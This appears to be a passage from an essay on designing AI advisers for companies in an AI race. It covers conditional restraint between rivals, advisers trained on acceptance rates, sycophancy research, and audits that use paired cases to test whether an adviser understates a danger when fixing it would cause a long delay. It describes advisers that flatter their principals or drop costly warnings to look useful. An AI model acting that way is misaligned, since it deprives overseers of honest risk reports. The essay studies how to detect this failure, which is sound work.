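In the earlier example, a step with a 10% chance of harm was worth 40 to the developer but carried an expected loss of 200 to others, leaving the world 160 worse off. An adviser loyal only to its principal has no reason to object to such a step, because it doesn't count losses to others.

An adviser that takes others into account should report expected losses to the developer separately from losses to other people. In this case it would report 50 for the developer and 200 for other people. If it gave only the total of 250, management might drop the step in the belief that doing so served the company. Once management discovered otherwise, it would have reason to distrust the adviser's warnings about dangers to the company itself.

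Customers may prefer an adviser that never mentions effects on strangers, but some principals do want to know about them, because they care or because they fear a scandal or a lawsuit. Others will take a step even after reading that it is a good bet for them and a bad one for everyone else. The adviser has to suggest ways to reduce the losses from holding back, both for these principals and for conscientious ones who would lose too much if they held back alone.

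### Holding back if the rival does

When a developer in a race heeds an adviser's objection, much of its loss comes from its rival's freedom to carry on. Suppose a risky step would bring the developer 40, with 10 from new customers and 30 from customers it takes from its rival. The rival can take the same step, and if both do, the 30s cancel out and each company gains 10. A developer that decides on its own to hold back gives up 40, whatever the rival does. If both companies hold back together, each gives up only the 10 it would have gained if both had gone ahead.

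The step also exposes other people to an expected loss of 200. A management team that gives strangers' losses a tenth of the weight of its own would count this as 20, so it would pay 10 to avoid the loss but not 40. An adviser could therefore recommend conditional restraint, "we hold back if they do", and draft the offer. If the rival accepts, other people also avoid the risk from the rival's step.

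Such offers often fail. Each company may wait for the other to begin, though a fixed starting date and short first commitments make this less likely. A third company that never joined can take customers from both. Competition law may also prevent the agreement, since it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to withhold products.

The rival may also promise to hold back and then go ahead in secret for the full 40. An agreement with verification deters this only if the expected penalty is greater than the gain. If inspectors would catch one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed 160. When the prize is a whole market, the necessary penalty may be more than any company could pay, so inspectors need a much better chance of catching violations.

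It is much easier to check what a company has done than whether its managers took an objection seriously. Anyone can see whether the company has released a product, and an inspector with access to its computers could probably tell whether a very large training run has started. An agreement should therefore cover visible actions, such as not releasing a product before specified tests, rather than how managers deliberate. Even then, inspectors may learn trade secrets, which gives each company a reason to keep them out.

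A law that binds every company can deal with the third company and remove the conflict with competition law. The compulsory checks in share trading worked roughly like this. But a national law doesn't bind foreign rivals. Legislators also write laws around dangers they already know, while an adviser is most useful for spotting a new danger in a particular project.

Lawmakers could instead require companies to report whenever they override an objection about a shared risk. A regulator would then hear of new dangers early. But a company could avoid having to report by not consulting the adviser, so the rule would work only if companies were also required to consult one and its quality were checked.

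### Advisers that learn which warnings people accept

Rewarding an adviser for how often people follow its advice puts all five design choices at risk. A vendor might train the adviser on whether people accept its suggestions, or customers might renew the advisers whose advice they usually took. In both cases, the surest way for an adviser to do well is to object only when its objections are easy to act on.

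For example, suppose an adviser raises 100 objections that call for small changes and 10 that would delay work by a month or cancel a product. Managers accept 90 of the small changes and two of the large ones, so the adviser's acceptance rate is 84%. If each small change avoids an expected loss of 5 and each large one avoids 400, the small changes save the company 450 and the large ones save it 800. If the adviser stops raising the large objections, its acceptance rate rises to 90%, but the company loses almost two thirds of the benefit.

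This failure would be harder to notice than ordinary flattery. A manager whose adviser corrects her several times a week might well consider it frank, and she wouldn't notice that it never questions the launch date.

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that current training methods already push in this direction, because answers that encourage risky actions tend to score well in short evaluations.

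The best evidence about what users reward comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). In that study, 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When forum readers had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Those it endorsed came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. In two of them, participants were also about 13% more inclined to return to the flattering AI.

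Two of these experiments had appeared in a 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The new experiment varied whether participants believed the advice came from a person or an AI. They trusted the advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said in a Stanford report (2026) that users know that models flatter them. The study suggests that cues pointing out a model's tendency to flatter could help users adjust how much they trust it.

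People also choose a flattering AI when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 500 participants talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% picked the flattering one to continue with. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than participants who picked another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussing their opinions rated an objective AI about 0.8 points lower on respect, on a five-point scale, than an AI with its ordinary settings.

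*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a contrary result from a large experiment in which 1,500 people made a series of economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. The AI offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from that leaning on average, apparently because the conversation also raised points they had overlooked. Users found the AI less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it even more flattering.

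These results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with an extra dose. Users may want roughly the amount they get now, which would discourage companies from adding more but wouldn't make them remove what is there. Participants in the economic tasks had also only just formed a preference, whereas those who discussed a conflict were defending their own conduct. A chief executive whose adviser questions her launch plan is probably closer to the second group.

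None of these experiments varied the cost of following the advice. The idea that an adviser stops objecting when that cost is high is a prediction from the incentives, and nobody has yet shown that it happens.

Satisfaction surveys would not reveal the problem, because in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the more people trusted and liked the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. An adviser can phrase an objection kindly as long as it keeps the substance, since Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human style changed people's judgement no more than a neutral one did.

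### Advisers that people switch off

An adviser that ignores acceptance altogether, by contrast, risks being disabled. If it catches 90% of dangers but annoys management so much that someone disables it a third of the way through the project, it catches only about 30% of them overall. An adviser that catches 60% but stays in use catches twice as many.

It therefore makes sense for an adviser to ration its objections, but choosing which ones to raise is difficult. Suppose a manager will listen to only one more objection this month. The adviser could propose a repair with an average benefit of 40.5, which she would accept nine times in ten, or urge her to drop a product, which has an average benefit of 100 but only a one-in-five chance of acceptance. Multiplying each benefit by its chance of acceptance gives about 36 for the repair and 20 for dropping the product, so the adviser would propose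 the repair.

That choice is sensible for a single month, but an adviser that makes it every month never mentions the product. The chance that a warning is accepted can also change. Penda's clinicians heeded more alerts after seeing cases in which an alert had been right. A principal who never hears warnings that are expensive to follow can't learn that some of them are correct.

Ranking objections by their benefit alone would keep the adviser from dropping them just because they are expensive to follow. To save the manager's patience, the adviser should instead drop objections with little at stake, combine related ones, and move cheap repairs to a weekly list. The company can also prevent the people whose plans the adviser criticizes from turning it off. If only the board can disable it, a project manager who is tired of the warnings has to explain to the board why it should be disabled,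 though this doesn't help if the board is tired of them too.

### What to measure

A company that wants to know whether its adviser is any good should record what happened after each objection, whether or not anyone heeded it. Overridden objections are the easiest to learn from, because the principal went ahead and the company can see whether the harm occurred. If the adviser put the chance of harm at 10% in each of 100 overridden cases, about ten should have led to harm. If none did, the adviser is almost certainly exaggerating the risk.

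Checking estimates of rare dangers takes far more cases. If the adviser gave a 1% chance of harm each time and was exactly right, there would still be a 37% chance that 100 overridden objections all passed without harm. It would take about 300 cases without harm to cast serious doubt on the estimate. Most companies wouldn't collect that many in years, so they would have to pool their records or count near misses as well. The overridden cases are also a biased sample, since managers tend to override the objections they find least convincing.

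When the principal follows an objection, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, but engineers can record whether they found the fault and whether the repair took as long as the adviser said. For minor risks, a company can also withhold a random tenth of the objections and compare the outcomes, much as Penda recorded silent alerts for clinicians who worked without the tool. It could not responsibly withhold objections about a danger to the public. It should also list the harms that occurred without any objection, because an adviser whose warnings were all correct may still have missed the worst accident.

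To catch an adviser that avoids warnings when following them would cause a long delay, testers can give it pairs of cases that differ only in the length of the delay. For example, the same fault in a new model might take a day to repair in one case and three months in the other, long enough to lose the race. The adviser may reasonably recommend different actions, but its estimate of the chance of harm should be the same. If the estimate is lower when the repair takes longer, the adviser has learned to understate dangers that its principal would rather not hear about. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits of flattery before a model's release, and those audits could include these paired cases.
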